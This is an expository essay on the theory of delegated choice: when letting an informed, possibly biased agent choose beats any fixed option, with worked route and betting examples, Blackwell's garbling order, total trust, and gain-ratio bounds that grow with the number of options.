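# Why delegating a choice to an informed agent can leave a principal better off than any single option it could pick alone

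## Fixing an option yourself or letting an informed agent choose

In economics and computer science, delegation means handing a decision to someone who knows more about it but may want something different. For example, a firm lets its engineers pick their own equipment, and a competition authority rules on whichever merger the companies propose. Economists have studied this as "the delegation problem" since the late 1970s, mostly asking how much freedom the better-informed party should have. A more basic question is why delegating should help the principal at all, when she could simply take the option that looks best to her.

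Suppose a traveller can reach a town by two routes. Exactly one of them is open, each with probability 1/2, and she cannot tell which. If she picks a route in advance, she arrives half the time, whichever she picks. If she lets a guide choose, and he knows which route is open and wants her to arrive, she arrives every time. This works even if he tells her nothing, because he can base the choice on which route is open.

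The traveller is the *principal*, the party whose payoff is at stake and who must either choose or delegate the choice. The guide is the *agent*, who is better informed. The *state* is whatever determines the payoffs (here, which route is open). The principal doesn't know the state and has only a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible states. Each route is an *option*, and the *menu* is the set of options she lets the agent choose from, either both routes or just one if she rules out the other.

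*Bias* is the part of the agent's payoff from an option that the principal does not share. In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) let option i be worth v_i to the principal and v_i + b_i to the agent, where b_i is the bias. In one of their examples, a firm buys a machine for a specialist who knows the brands. The firm cares about quality minus price. The specialist cares only about quality because he does not pay, so his bias towards each brand equals its price. Adding the same amount to every b_i changes nothing, because the agent still ranks the options in the same order. A flat fee per trip therefore does not affect a guide's choice of route, but a commission from an inn on the left-hand route can. Suppose he values the traveller's arrival at 1, as she does, and the commission at b. When only the right-hand route is open, he gets 1 from going right and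 b from going left. If b is below 1, he still gets her to the town every time. If b is above 1, he goes left whatever the state, and she arrives half the time, just as if she had named the left-hand route herself.

The last term is *commitment*, the power to announce a rule in advance and be believed to follow it. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, borrow the phrase "loaned, not owned" to describe delegated decision rights, since an owner who has let a manager decide can always overrule him afterwards. In their model, the manager wants every investment to be larger than the owner would like, by a constant amount. An owner who cannot commit will cut whatever he recommends. He expects this and distorts his report, so in equilibrium she learns only a rough interval containing the right size. If she can commit to leaving his choice alone within some limits, she may do better,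 even though she will regret particular decisions.

### The three payoffs

Write X_i for what option i pays the principal, a random quantity as far as she is concerned. Three averages matter.

The *best fixed option* has an expected payoff of B = max over i of E[X_i], the highest of the options' average payoffs over the states.

The *full-information payoff*, which economists call the first-best, is F = E[max over i of X_i], the average payoff from choosing the best option in each state.

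D is the *delegated payoff*, the average of what the principal gets when the agent chooses or proposes under her rules.

Each route yields 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both have mean 1/2 and B = 1/2. In either state the better route yields 1, so F = 1. D is also 1 with the well-meaning guide, but it falls to 1/2 with the guide whose commission exceeds 1.

Naming an option is itself a kind of delegation. If the traveller tells the guide that he may take the left-hand route and no other, he "chooses" left in every state and she gets E[X_left]. Every fixed option is in this sense a menu with one entry. A principal who looks for the best menu therefore has all the fixed options among her candidates, and cannot end up below B. Nor can she end up above F, because in no state does the agent's pick pay more than the best option in that state. So for the best menu

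B ≤ D ≤ F.

The best menu does at least as well as any single option, but a badly chosen menu can do worse. If a guide wants the traveller lost and she allows him both routes, he will take the closed one every time, and D = 0. With such a guide, she should name the route herself. The guarantee also depends on the principal being able to enforce her prohibitions. Khodabakhsh and colleagues study a version in which the agent has an outside option that the principal cannot forbid. Their model covers a seller who decides which items to offer to a customer who can always leave without buying, or buy elsewhere. The customer may then refuse even a single offered item, so a menu of one no longer guarantees what that item would have earned if the customer had been bound to take it.

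With those provisos, it is no surprise that a principal who delegates well can match her best fixed option. What needs explaining is when she does strictly better, and by how much. The measure of that is the *gain ratio*, D/B. The *delegation gap*, D/F, measures something else, namely the share of the full-information payoff that she secures. The well-meaning guide gives a gain ratio of 2 and a delegation gap of 1; the guide with the large commission gives 1 and 1/2. The two are connected by an identity,

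D/B = (D/F) × (F/B),

so a result about the delegation gap turns into a result about the gain only for someone who also knows how far F lies above B.

### What "non-delegated" means in the literature

Much of the quantitative work concerns D/F. In *delegated search*, an agent looks through candidates and proposes one, which the principal checks and then accepts or rejects. Researchers in this area compare her result with her "non-delegated" utility. This term refers to F, though a newcomer will naturally take it to mean B, which is what she would get by keeping the decision to herself.

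Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, take as their benchmark a principal who draws as many candidates as the agent would have drawn and keeps her favourite. In Bechtel and Dughmi's *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (2020), the non-delegating principal likewise inspects the options and chooses among them herself. *Delegated Online Search* (2022) calls the same quantity the principal's "best option in hindsight". Kleinberg and Kleinberg grant that in many settings the principal would lack the ability or resources to carry out this search. They use it as an ideal reference point, much as computer scientists judge a fast approximate algorithm against an optimum that nobody can compute.

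Their best-known result is that the principal can always secure at least half of this benchmark, using nothing more than a threshold rule, which here means accepting only proposals above some minimum value to her. Someone who has misread the benchmark will conclude that delegating can cost her half of what she would have had alone. Take ten independent options, each of which pays 1 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing. Naming one gives B = 0.1. The chance that at least one of the ten pays is 1 − 0.9^10, so F is about 0.65. Half of F is about 0.33, more than three times what she could get by naming an option. For the two routes, on the other hand, half of F is exactly B, and a guarantee of one half would add nothing to what she already had. (The theorem does not cover the routes anyway, since it requires independent payoffs and the routes are perfectly opposed.)

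The ten-option comparison relies on Bechtel and Dughmi, who extend the guarantee of one half to options that the principal can tell apart by name. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's main model, she cannot name an option because the candidates are draws that only the agent can make. Without him she is left with the status quo, worth zero, so B would overstate what she could get alone.

The term "delegation gap" has two opposite meanings. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of search problems in which each option costs something to inspect, introduces it as how much the principal loses by delegating. Bechtel and Dughmi define it as the fraction she keeps of what she would have gained by searching herself, in the worst case across a family of problems. Under their definition, a larger gap is better for her. *Delegated Pandora's box* (2022) constructs an example whose delegation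 gap shrinks towards zero, roughly like 1/n, which means the principal in that example keeps almost none of that gain.

A third benchmark, besides B and F, is D, the value of the best possible menu. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that when the options' values are independent, a simple rule that admits only options below a maximum bias gets at least a third of D. They compare with D because in their model no menu can guarantee a constant share of F. A "constant-factor guarantee" can therefore mean quite different things depending on the benchmark.

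### Where the problem comes from, and why nobody gets paid

Amador and Bagwell (2011), in *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps*, credit the economist Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis with first defining and analysing the delegation problem. Holmström (1979) says in a footnote to *Moral hazard and observability* that he submitted the thesis, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, to Stanford in December 1977. Other writers, including Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, date it to 1978. Holmström published his paper *On The Theory of Delegation* in 1984.

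*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) summarises Holmström's set-up, in which the options are points on a line, such as the size of a budget. The principal announces a set of permitted points, and the agent, who alone sees the state, picks his favourite from it. Holmström mostly considered sets that form a single unbroken range, and found that an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get a wider range.

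He also saw that, if the principal can commit, letting the agent choose from a menu is no different from requesting a report and, in a line that Alonso and Matouschek quote, "promising to act on the information in a particular way". Suppose the traveller asks the guide which route is open and promises to take the one he names. He can bring about either route by answering "left" or "right", and because she never sees the state herself, only his own interest gives him a reason to answer truthfully. She has therefore offered him a menu of two routes. The same reasoning works for any deterministic rule. The options it can produce in response to some report are the menu, and the agent will give the report that leads to the one he likes best.

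In the routes example, the traveller could pay the guide to choose the open route. Suppose the guide has a commission of b = 1.2, so he always goes left, and the traveller promises him 0.25, in the same units, if she arrives. When only the right-hand route is open, going right is now worth 1.25 to him and going left 1.2, so he goes right. She always arrives and keeps 0.75 after paying him, compared with 0.5 without the payment. There would be much less to study about delegation if such contracts were always available.

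Principals often cannot, or do not, tie payments to what the agent does. Amador and Bagwell point out that the law may bar a regulator from basing payments to a firm on the firm's actions, and that social or ethical considerations discourage such payments elsewhere. In trade agreements, which they study, governments rarely pay one another to settle disputes. Hajiaghayi and Shin give the case of an investor who relies on a financial adviser whose contract does not depend on the investor's returns. Armstrong and Vickers note that an employee usually has several tasks, and rewarding the one that the employer can measure may lead him to neglect the others. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek 2008) shows that without such payments, the principal's contracting problem reduces to choosing the set of decisions from which the agent may pick.

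The value of that power depends on what she can observe, so the literature covers different arrangements. The guide with b = 1.2 is a convenient test case for them.

In the simplest arrangement, she lists the allowed options by name and the agent picks one, as in the model of Khodabakhsh and colleagues, where she cannot verify the value of any option. If both routes are on the list, this guide takes her left every time, and no list gives her more than 1/2.

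Armstrong and Vickers, and later Kleinberg and Kleinberg, let the agent propose one option. The principal can check its payoff but never sees his other options. Suppose the traveller accepts only a route that the guide can show is open, and otherwise stays at home, which is worth 0 to both of them. When only the right-hand route is open, the guide now earns 0 by proposing left and 1 by proposing right, so he proposes right. The traveller arrives every time, without paying him or changing what he wants.

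The third arrangement moves the power to commit to the informed side, which decides in advance what to reveal and leaves the principal to act on it. This is called *Bayesian persuasion*, after a 2011 paper of that name by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. If the traveller goes left whenever she has no reason to prefer either route, the guide does best to tell her nothing. Silence gives him 1.7 on average (an even chance of her arrival, plus a certain commission), while always telling her the truth gives him 1.6. She then arrives half the time, and she can do no worse than that because she can ignore whatever he reveals and act on her prior. But he withholds the information that could have doubled her payoff.

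## Why an informed chooser can beat every fixed option

Bias can cancel out everything an agent knows, so the value of his knowledge is easiest to see when he has none. Suppose the agent wants exactly what the principal wants and sees the state. He picks whichever option pays her most, and she gets F. That she cannot lose by this is the inequality

E[max over i of X_i] ≥ max over i of E[X_i].

In each state, the highest payoff available is at least the payoff of any single option j, because j is one of the options. An inequality that holds in every state also holds on average, so F ≥ E[X_j]. This is true of every j, including the best fixed option, so F ≥ B.

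Let j be the best fixed option. The gain, F − B, is the average amount by which j falls short of the best payoff in each state. That shortfall is never negative, so its average is zero only if j has no shortfall in any state that can occur. The gain is therefore positive exactly when no single option is best, or tied for best, in every possible state.

An informed agent helps when the principal is uncertain how her options rank. Suppose one shop will earn 100 or nothing depending on the weather, and another will always earn 10 less than the first. The owner knows very little about her profits, but she has no use for a forecaster, because the first shop is better in any weather. Now suppose one option always pays 5 and a gamble pays 8 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble averages 4, so on her own she would take the safe 5. An agent who can see how the gamble will turn out takes it whenever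 it pays 8 and the safe 5 otherwise, so she averages 6.5. If she had excluded the gamble because of its lower average, she would have averaged only 5. When the agent always picks the best option for her, adding an option can never lower her average payoff, though how much it raises that average depends on how the payoffs are spread.

### An agent who sees only part of the state

Most agents have evidence about the state and cannot see it directly. Call what the agent observes the signal, s. He works out the average payoff of each option given s and takes the highest, so the principal gets

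D = E[max over i of E[X_i | s]].

Each option's average given the signal, averaged over all signals, is E[X_i], so the earlier proof also applies with signals in place of states. D is therefore at least B, and it is strictly higher exactly when no single option is best after every signal the agent might receive.

The traveller again has two routes, one open and one closed. The guide has glimpsed them from a distance, and his impression of which one is open is right 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time. His accuracy is the same whichever route is open. The table gives her chance of arriving.

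| Accuracy of the guide's impression | Routes equally likely to be open | Left-hand route open with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No guide (B) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With even odds, any accuracy above one half helps, and the gain ratios are 1.2, 1.6 and 2 for accuracies of 60, 80 and 100 per cent. When the left-hand route has a 70 per cent chance of being open, a guide who is 60 per cent accurate adds nothing. Suppose he thinks he saw that the right-hand route was open. The chance that it was open and he saw correctly is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, while the chance that the left-hand route was open and he was mistaken is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. He should go left, as she would have done without him. At 80 per cent accuracy the two figures become 0.24 and 0.14, so he should go right, and the gain ratio is about 1.14.

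If the payoff from the best choice is plotted against the probability p that the left-hand route is open, the graph is a V, because the principal goes left when p is above one half and gets p, and otherwise goes right and gets 1 − p. Skyrms uses this graph in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched it in an unpublished note in the 1920s. A signal replaces the prior with one of several new probabilities, which average out to the prior. With the 60 per cent guide and a prior of 0.7, the new probabilities are about 0.78 and 0.61. Both lie on the same arm of the V, so the average payoff stays at 0.7. With the 80 per cent guide they lie on opposite arms, and the line joining them runs above the V, so the average payoff is higher than 0.7.

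The difference D − B is the *expected value of information*, the most the principal should pay for the agent's help. At even odds, the 60 per cent guide raises her chance of arriving by 0.1 and the 80 per cent guide raises it by 0.3.

### Which of two agents knows more

In both columns the more accurate guide is at least as good as the less accurate one. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. This holds when the second source is a *garbling* of the first, meaning that someone could produce its reports by adding noise to the first source's reports without knowing the state. The 60 per cent guide is a garbling of the 80 per cent guide, because reversing each of the 80 per cent guide's reports with probability 1/3 makes them correct 60 per cent of the time (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6).

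Anyone with the better source can add the noise herself and carry out any plan that the worse source allows, so nobody prefers the garbled source, whatever her prior and payoffs. Blackwell also proved the harder converse, that if everyone weakly prefers one source, the other must be a garbling of it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this by comparing the plans that each source allows. A plan gives the chance of each choice in each state. If the second source is not a garbling of the first, it allows some plan that the first does not. A plane then separates that plan from all those the first source allows, and its slope gives a prior and a set of payoffs under which the second source does strictly better.

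For many pairs of sources, neither passes the test against the other, which is why *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ordering as partial. Suppose one guide always reports correctly when the left-hand route is open, but reports "left" half the time when the right-hand route is open. Another is right 70 per cent of the time whichever route is open. At even odds, the first guide gets the traveller there with probability 0.75 and the second with 0.7. If the right-hand route is open two times in three, the second guide still gives 0.7, but the first gives 2/3, which the traveller could get without a guide by always going right. A principal therefore has to know what decision she will delegate before she can choose between the two guides.

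### Good's argument and what it takes for granted

The statistician I. J. Good used the same inequality in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) to argue that a better-informed bet has a higher expected payoff. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, presents this as an answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything she knows to one based only on the jockey's name, if both are correct relative to their evidence. C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes had raised the same problem decades before Ayer.

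His proof compares choosing now with making a free observation first. For each possible result k and each act j, let g(k, j) be the probability of k times the average payoff of j given k. Someone who chooses now picks one act for all results and gets, on average, the maximum over j of the sum over k of g(k, j). Someone who looks first picks the best act for each result and gets, on average, the sum over k of the maximum over j of g(k, j). The second amount is never smaller than the first, and the two are equal when some act is best after every result. Torsell finds forerunners in Ramsey's note, in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

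Skyrms lists the assumptions behind the proof. One is that looking does not change the state. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. The theorem also needs a decision theory that does not treat one's own choice as evidence about the state. In his example, a box holds a million dollars only if a good predictor foresaw that you would take it and leave a visible thousand behind. A person who judges acts by what they indicate will refuse a peek into the box, because she expects that after looking she would take both the box and the thousand, which would be a sign that the box is empty.

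Finally, the decision maker must be sure that she will revise her probabilities correctly after seeing the evidence and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a gambler who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then deliberately places the worst bet. In Good's problem, the same person looks and chooses, so she needs this confidence only in herself, but when she delegates, she needs it in the agent.

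Delegating may not leave the principal better off, even if the agent means well and has real evidence. Suppose the guide's impression of which route is open is right 60 per cent of the time, and the left-hand route is open 70 per cent of the time. If he follows his impression and ignores those odds, the traveller arrives 60 per cent of the time, but she would arrive 70 per cent of the time by always going left. Too little confidence can do just as much harm. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) models a principal who can either delegate or act on what she knew beforehand. In the model, if the agent makes too little use of his information, she should decide for herself and avoid his bias. She never delegates to an extremely underconfident agent who is biased on average, but delegating to an extremely overconfident one can be best for her.

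### Total trust

How good do the agent's beliefs have to be, then, before she can safely hand him any decision at all? Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, give an exact answer for an agent who shares her payoffs. In their model there are finitely many states, and in each one the agent has some set of probabilities, which need not be sensible. The principal has her prior, and as she does not know the state, she does not know what he believes either. She *totally trusts* him if, for every quantity X and every number t,

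E[X | the agent's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

where the expectation is hers. In words, if all she learned was that he puts X at t or more, she would put it at t or more as well. They prove that she totally trusts him if and only if, for every set of options, she expects at least as much from letting him choose as from any option she could fix.

With two options, total trust implies that delegating is at least as good for the principal as always picking either one. Let X be the value of the first option minus the value of the second. The agent picks the first option when his estimate of X is positive. If the principal totally trusts him, then her own estimate of X, given that his is positive, is positive too. So letting him switch from the second option to the first in those cases cannot lower her expected value. The same argument with the options swapped shows that delegating is also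 at least as good as always picking the first.

Conversely, suppose total trust fails for some X. For example, given that he values X at 10 or more, she would value it at only 7. Suppose he then chooses for her between X and a sure payment just under 10. He takes X when he values it at 10 or more, and the sure payment otherwise. Since she expects X to be worth only 7 when he takes it, she would do better by choosing the sure payment herself. Any failure of total trust gives rise to a similar decision, in which delegating leaves her worse off than a fixed option.

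Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work through a small case in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, with two states, a and b, that the principal considers equally likely. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to a when the state is a, and probability 0.9 to b when the state is b. One option is worth 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and the other is worth the reverse, so each has an expected value of 0 for the principal. In state a, the agent expects 0.6 from the first option and −0.6 from the second, so he chooses the first. In state b, he expects −0.8 and 0.8, so he chooses the second. He chooses the better option in both states, so delegation is worth 1 to the principal.

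Delegation here is worth 1 and the best fixed option is worth 0, so the gain ratio would be 1 divided by 0. Adding 1 to every payoff would make the ratio 2 to 1, and adding 9 would make it 10 to 9, but the difference would still be 1. The ratio is informative only when a payoff of zero has a definite meaning, such as what the principal gets if nothing happens.

The agent in this example is less sure than he could be, but this doesn't lower the principal's payoff, because he chooses correctly whenever he gives the true state a probability above one half. In other decisions, his uncertainty would lower it. Suppose a bet pays 1 in state a and −9 in state b, and he can refuse it. In state a he expects 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 and refuses, so she misses a payoff that full information would have given her. Delegation is then worth 0, the same as refusing outright. Total trust guarantees her at least B, but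 she may still get much less than F.

She also would not adopt his probabilities as her own. If she learned that he gave probability 0.8 to state a, she would be certain that the state was a. Philosophers have often held that deferring to an expert means adopting the expert's exact probability, a principle they call Reflection. Dorst and colleagues point out that under Reflection nobody could defer to an expert who has any doubt about whether his own opinions are the right ones to follow. Total trust allows deference to such an expert, but it still rules out deferring to an agent whose beliefs run against the truth. If he gives 0.8 to b in state a and 0.8 to a in state b, he loses the two-way bet every time, and delegation is worth −1.

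A good average record on one measure of accuracy is not enough for total trust. Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the agent's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on *every* reasonable measure, meaning every measure on which people expect to score best by giving their real estimate. In one of their examples, the principal expects the agent to have a smaller average squared error than she has on every proposition. But half the time he is 90 per cent sure of a proposition that she would consider 80 per cent likely if she knew his estimate. If she lets him decide whether to pay 0.85 for a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true, he buys it when he is 90 per cent sure, and she loses 0.05 on average each time. The other half of the time he is only 40 per cent sure and declines, so her average loss is 0.025 overall. She would have lost nothing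 by declining every time.

### Delegating one kind of decision

Few principals want to delegate everything. People rely on weather forecasters for the weather but not for advice on shares. When the agent decides only one question, delegation can benefit the principal even if the principal disagrees with much of what the agent does.

Herrmann and colleagues show this with a bet on rain. The principal thinks rain has probability 0.5. Someone will offer a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price x she does not yet know. The agent shares her payoffs, and his probability of rain is either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks his probabilities are far too cautious. If she learned that his probability was 0.6, she would be certain of rain, and if she learned that it was 0.4, she would be certain of a dry day.

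Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if it rains is priced at 0.5. The agent buys it exactly when it is going to rain, which is worth 0.25 on average to the principal, while always buying and never buying are each worth 0. At a price of 0.9 he never buys, and at 0.1 he always buys, as she would have done on her own. So she should delegate whatever the price turns out to be. At 0.9, however, she could do better if she could ask for his probability of rain and act on it herself. If he told her 0.6, she would be sure that the ticket would pay, so she would buy it even though he would not. This would earn her 0.05 on average, while delegating would earn her nothing.

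*Local Trust*, a post based on the paper by Dorst and colleagues, describes a less extreme forecaster. She gives rain a probability of 100, 75, 25 or 0 per cent. She says 75 a third of the time, and it then rains 70 per cent of the time. She says 100 one time in fifteen and is always right. Overall, it rains 40 per cent of the time. At a price of 0.72, she buys the ticket whenever she says 75 or 100. The purchases at 75 lose 0.02 each on average and those at 100 gain 0.28, for an average gain of about 0.012 per forecast. That is a little better than never buying, even though anyone who knew her record would refuse the ticket when she says 75. Dorst and colleagues prove that preferring to delegate every decision about a question implies total trust on that question. They conjecture that the converse also holds, but leave it open.

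### When the agent's values may differ too

Herrmann and colleagues ask how close an AI system's values must be to a person's before that person should let it decide. They must be very close if the person would delegate every decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if she prefers delegation in every problem, then once she learned what the agent believes and values, the agent would have to share every strict preference she had between two acts.

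The proof turns any disagreement between the principal and the agent into a decision problem where delegating leaves her worse off. In the rain bet, they disagree about the ticket at 0.9 when his probability is 0.6. If the ticket offered at 0.9 is valid only when his probability is 0.6, and is otherwise void and free, always accepting it is worth 0.05 to her. He turns it down, so delegation is worth 0. The disagreement did no harm when the only offers were ordinary tickets, because at 0.9 the dry days made buying a bad idea for her too. Once the set of possible problems includes offers this specific, every disagreement leaves her worse off in at least one of them. The same is true of a difference in values.

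"Every problem" is a demanding condition, so this result rules out little that a careful principal would want to do. A guide who earns a small commission of 0.3 for going left will still take the open route when only one is open. If both are open and the traveller values the right-hand one only 0.2 more because it is prettier, he will go left. She can rely on him to find an open route, and decide for herself which of two open routes she prefers. Herrmann and colleagues propose that when she does not know which problems will come up, she should average the losses from his mistakes over the problems she expects, and delegate if that average is no higher than the average loss from her own mistakes. They assume that both parties maximise expected utility, but grant that AI systems often do not, and argue that systems whose aims are harder to discern will make the problem worse.

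The agent may also have options that the principal lacks, called his *reach*. In one example, the two have the same beliefs and values, and each faces one box at random, which they may open or leave shut. The principal's three possible boxes are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if opened. She opens either of the first two but not the third, so she averages about 0.67. The agent's box may be one of those three or one of two others, worth 2.5 and 5, and he averages 1.9. He could charge her a fee of 1.2 and still leave her slightly better off, although their preferences over the fee would differ. The agent also supplies reach in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model of delegated search, where only he can draw the candidates.

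If the agent can take options that the principal cannot, the ceiling on D no longer holds when F counts only the options she could have taken herself. Herrmann and colleagues give an extreme case in which the worst of the agent's options is better for her than the best of her own, so she gains by delegating even to someone who is trying to hurt her. But an agent with more options may also have worse ones, and a hostile agent will use them.

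## How the gain grows with the number of options

When the agent chooses among the principal's own options, D cannot exceed F, so the gain ratio D/B is at most F/B. This bound depends on the number of options and on how their payoffs are spread.

### A ceiling of n

Suppose there are n options and none of them can pay less than zero. In any state the highest payoff is at most the sum of all the payoffs, so

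F ≤ E[X_1] + E[X_2] + … + E[X_n] ≤ nB.

The second step holds because no option has a mean above B. So with ten options, an informed agent can multiply the principal's payoff by at most ten.

F equals nB only when both steps are equalities. The highest payoff equals the sum only if at most one option has a nonzero payoff in each state, and the means add up to nB only if they are all equal. The traveller's two routes satisfy both conditions. So do a hundred routes if exactly one is open and each is equally likely to be the open one. She would arrive one time in a hundred if she picked a route herself and every time if she followed a guide who knew which was open, so the ratio F/B is 100. If instead two of ten equally likely routes are always open, B is 0.2 and the ratio falls to 5. If exactly one of ten is open but one particular route is open 91 per cent of the time, the ratio is only about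 1.1.

The agent's knowledge also limits the gain. If he can receive only k different signals, he makes at most k different choices, and the principal would lose nothing by removing the other options from the menu. The same argument then gives D ≤ kB. An agent who sees the state itself has one signal for each state, so F is at most B times the number of possible states. For example, a guide who faces a hundred routes and knows only whether the open one lies north or south of a river can at most double the traveller's chances. With fifty routes on each side, he raises them from 1/100 to 1/50.

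A noisy signal counts for less than a whole one. For each signal s, let c_s be the highest probability with which any state produces s. The part of option i's mean that comes from occasions when the agent receives s is at most c_s × E[X_i], and hence at most c_s × B. Adding over the signals gives

D ≤ B × (sum of the c_s).

The guide whose impression of two routes is right 60 per cent of the time thinks "left" with probability at most 0.6, whichever route is open, and the same is true of "right". He can therefore multiply her payoff by at most 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. He reached that limit when the two routes were equally likely to be open, and the 80 per cent guide reached his limit of 1.6. When the left-hand route was open 70 per cent of the time, the 60 per cent guide did not raise her payoff, and the 80 per cent guide multiplied it by only 1.14.

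### Prizes that get rarer as options are added

Routes of which exactly one is open are a special case, because learning that one is open settles all the others. Suppose instead that each of n options pays 1 with probability 1/n, independently of the rest, and otherwise pays nothing. On average there is one prize, however many options there are. As with the ten options described earlier, B is the chance that a single option pays, 1/n, and F is the chance that at least one does, 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. The ratio is

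F/B = n(1 − (1 − 1/n)^n),

which is 1.5 for two options, 6.5 for ten and 63.4 for a hundred.

As n grows, F approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the ratio is roughly 0.63n. The ratio is less than n because some states have two or more prizes, and she can take only one. Such states must exist because the average number of prizes is one and some states have none.

*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) uses the same options with prizes worth n, so B stays at 1 while F grows in proportion to n. The agent may not pass this gain on to the principal. In an almost identical instance from Khodabakhsh and colleagues, the agent's bias makes him take the highest-numbered option on any menu, whether or not it yields a prize, and the principal gets about 1/n.

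If n independent options each have probability p of paying the same prize, the ratio of the expected payoff from delegating to that from any single option is (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p. For ten options, this is about 2.0 when p is 1/2, 6.5 when p is 1/10 and 9.6 when p is 1/100. The ratio approaches its ceiling of n as p approaches 0, because rare prizes seldom coincide.

### Other kinds of payoff

Most options have payoffs between zero and a jackpot. The table gives F/B for several kinds of payoff. The options' payoffs are independent and identically distributed in every row except the last.

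| Payoff of each option | F/B | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 2n/(n + 1) | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Exponential | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 1.5 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | close to 1.77√n − 1 | 1.67 | 4.68 | 16.75 |
| 1 with probability 1/n, otherwise 0 | n(1 − (1 − 1/n)^n) | 1.5 | 6.51 | 63.4 |
| Exactly one option pays, all equally likely | n | 2 | 10 | 100 |

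The first two rows follow from averages for the largest of n draws, which Balakrishnan, Buono and Longobardi (2020) quote in *On cumulative entropies in terms of moments of order statistics*. For the uniform distribution, n random points cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the highest point averages n/(n + 1), compared with 1/2 for a single draw.

The exponential distribution is the usual model of waiting times when the time already waited doesn't affect the time remaining. If n light bulbs have independent, exponentially distributed lifetimes with average 1, the first fails after 1/n on average. The other n − 1 are still as good as new, so the next failure comes after another 1/(n − 1) on average, and so on until the last bulb, which lasts 1 longer on average. The longest-lived bulb therefore lasts 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average, roughly the natural logarithm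 of n plus 0.58.

Pareto payoffs have a heavier tail, so very large values are more common. Economists often use the Pareto distribution to model incomes and firm sizes. Here the chance that an option pays more than x is 1/(1 + x)^a, where a is the *tail index* and a smaller a makes very large payoffs more likely. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness*, a 2015 paper on online learning, contains a short proof that the best payoff among n options grows no faster than n^(1/a) when a is above 1.

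 In the proof, *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* picks a cut-off u. The best payoff is at most u plus whatever it has in excess of u, and the chance that the best of n exceeds some value x is at most n times the chance that a single option does. Adding up those chances over all x above u gives

F ≤ u + n/((a − 1)(1 + u)^(a − 1)).

Setting u = n^(1/a) − 1, the value that a single option exceeds with probability 1/n, makes the right-hand side a little less than a/(a − 1) × n^(1/a). Since the mean is 1/(a − 1), the ratio is at most a × n^(1/a). With a tail index of 2 and 100 options, this bound is 20 and the true ratio is 16.75. With a tail index of 3, the ratio grows like the cube root of n, and as the index falls towards 1, it grows almost in proportion to n.

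The same cut-off gives a rule of thumb for lighter tails. *On the maximum of random assignment process* (2022) proves that for many unbounded payoffs, F is close to the value that one option exceeds with probability 1/n. For the exponential, this value is the natural logarithm of n. *On the Properties of the Maximum of a Random Assignment Process* (2025) gives two conditions for this result. If an option can pay less than zero, its average loss must be finite. Halving p must also change the value exceeded with probability p by a proportion that shrinks to zero as p does. Pareto payoffs fail the second condition, since halving p always multiplies the value by about 2^(1/a). For them, the rule gives the right growth rate but is off by a constant factor.

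### When the options stay the same and only their number grows

Ten options that each pay with probability 1/10 give a ratio of 6.5. Adding ninety more such options raises it to just under 10, and adding still more can't raise it above 10. In the prize example, the ratio reached 63.4 with a hundred options because each paid with probability only 1/100.

In general, suppose the options' payoffs are independent draws from a distribution that does not depend on n, with no negative values and a mean μ above zero. Let M be the least upper bound on the payoffs, or infinity if they are unbounded. Then F/B tends to M/μ as n grows. For any c below M, each option exceeds c with some probability q above zero, so the chance that none does is (1 − q)^n, which tends to zero. F is therefore at least c × (1 − (1 − q)^n), which tends to c. This holds for every c below M, and F cannot exceed M, so F tends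 to M while B stays at μ.

The uniform payoffs in the table have M = 1 and μ = 1/2, so their ratio rises toward 2 but never exceeds it. Exponential and Pareto payoffs have no largest value, and their ratios grow without limit. For a fixed distribution, the ratio can grow without limit only if payoffs are unbounded. If the largest possible payoff is at most three times the average, delegating can at most triple the principal's payoff.

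Even with unbounded payoffs, each new option adds less than the one before. Let G(x) be the probability that an option pays x or less. When the principal has k options, another one raises F by

∫ G(x)^k (1 − G(x)) dx,

which adds up, over every x, the chance that the first k all pay x or less and the new one pays more. The quantity under the integral shrinks as k grows. For exponential payoffs with a mean of 1, the tenth option adds 1/10 and the hundredth 1/100.

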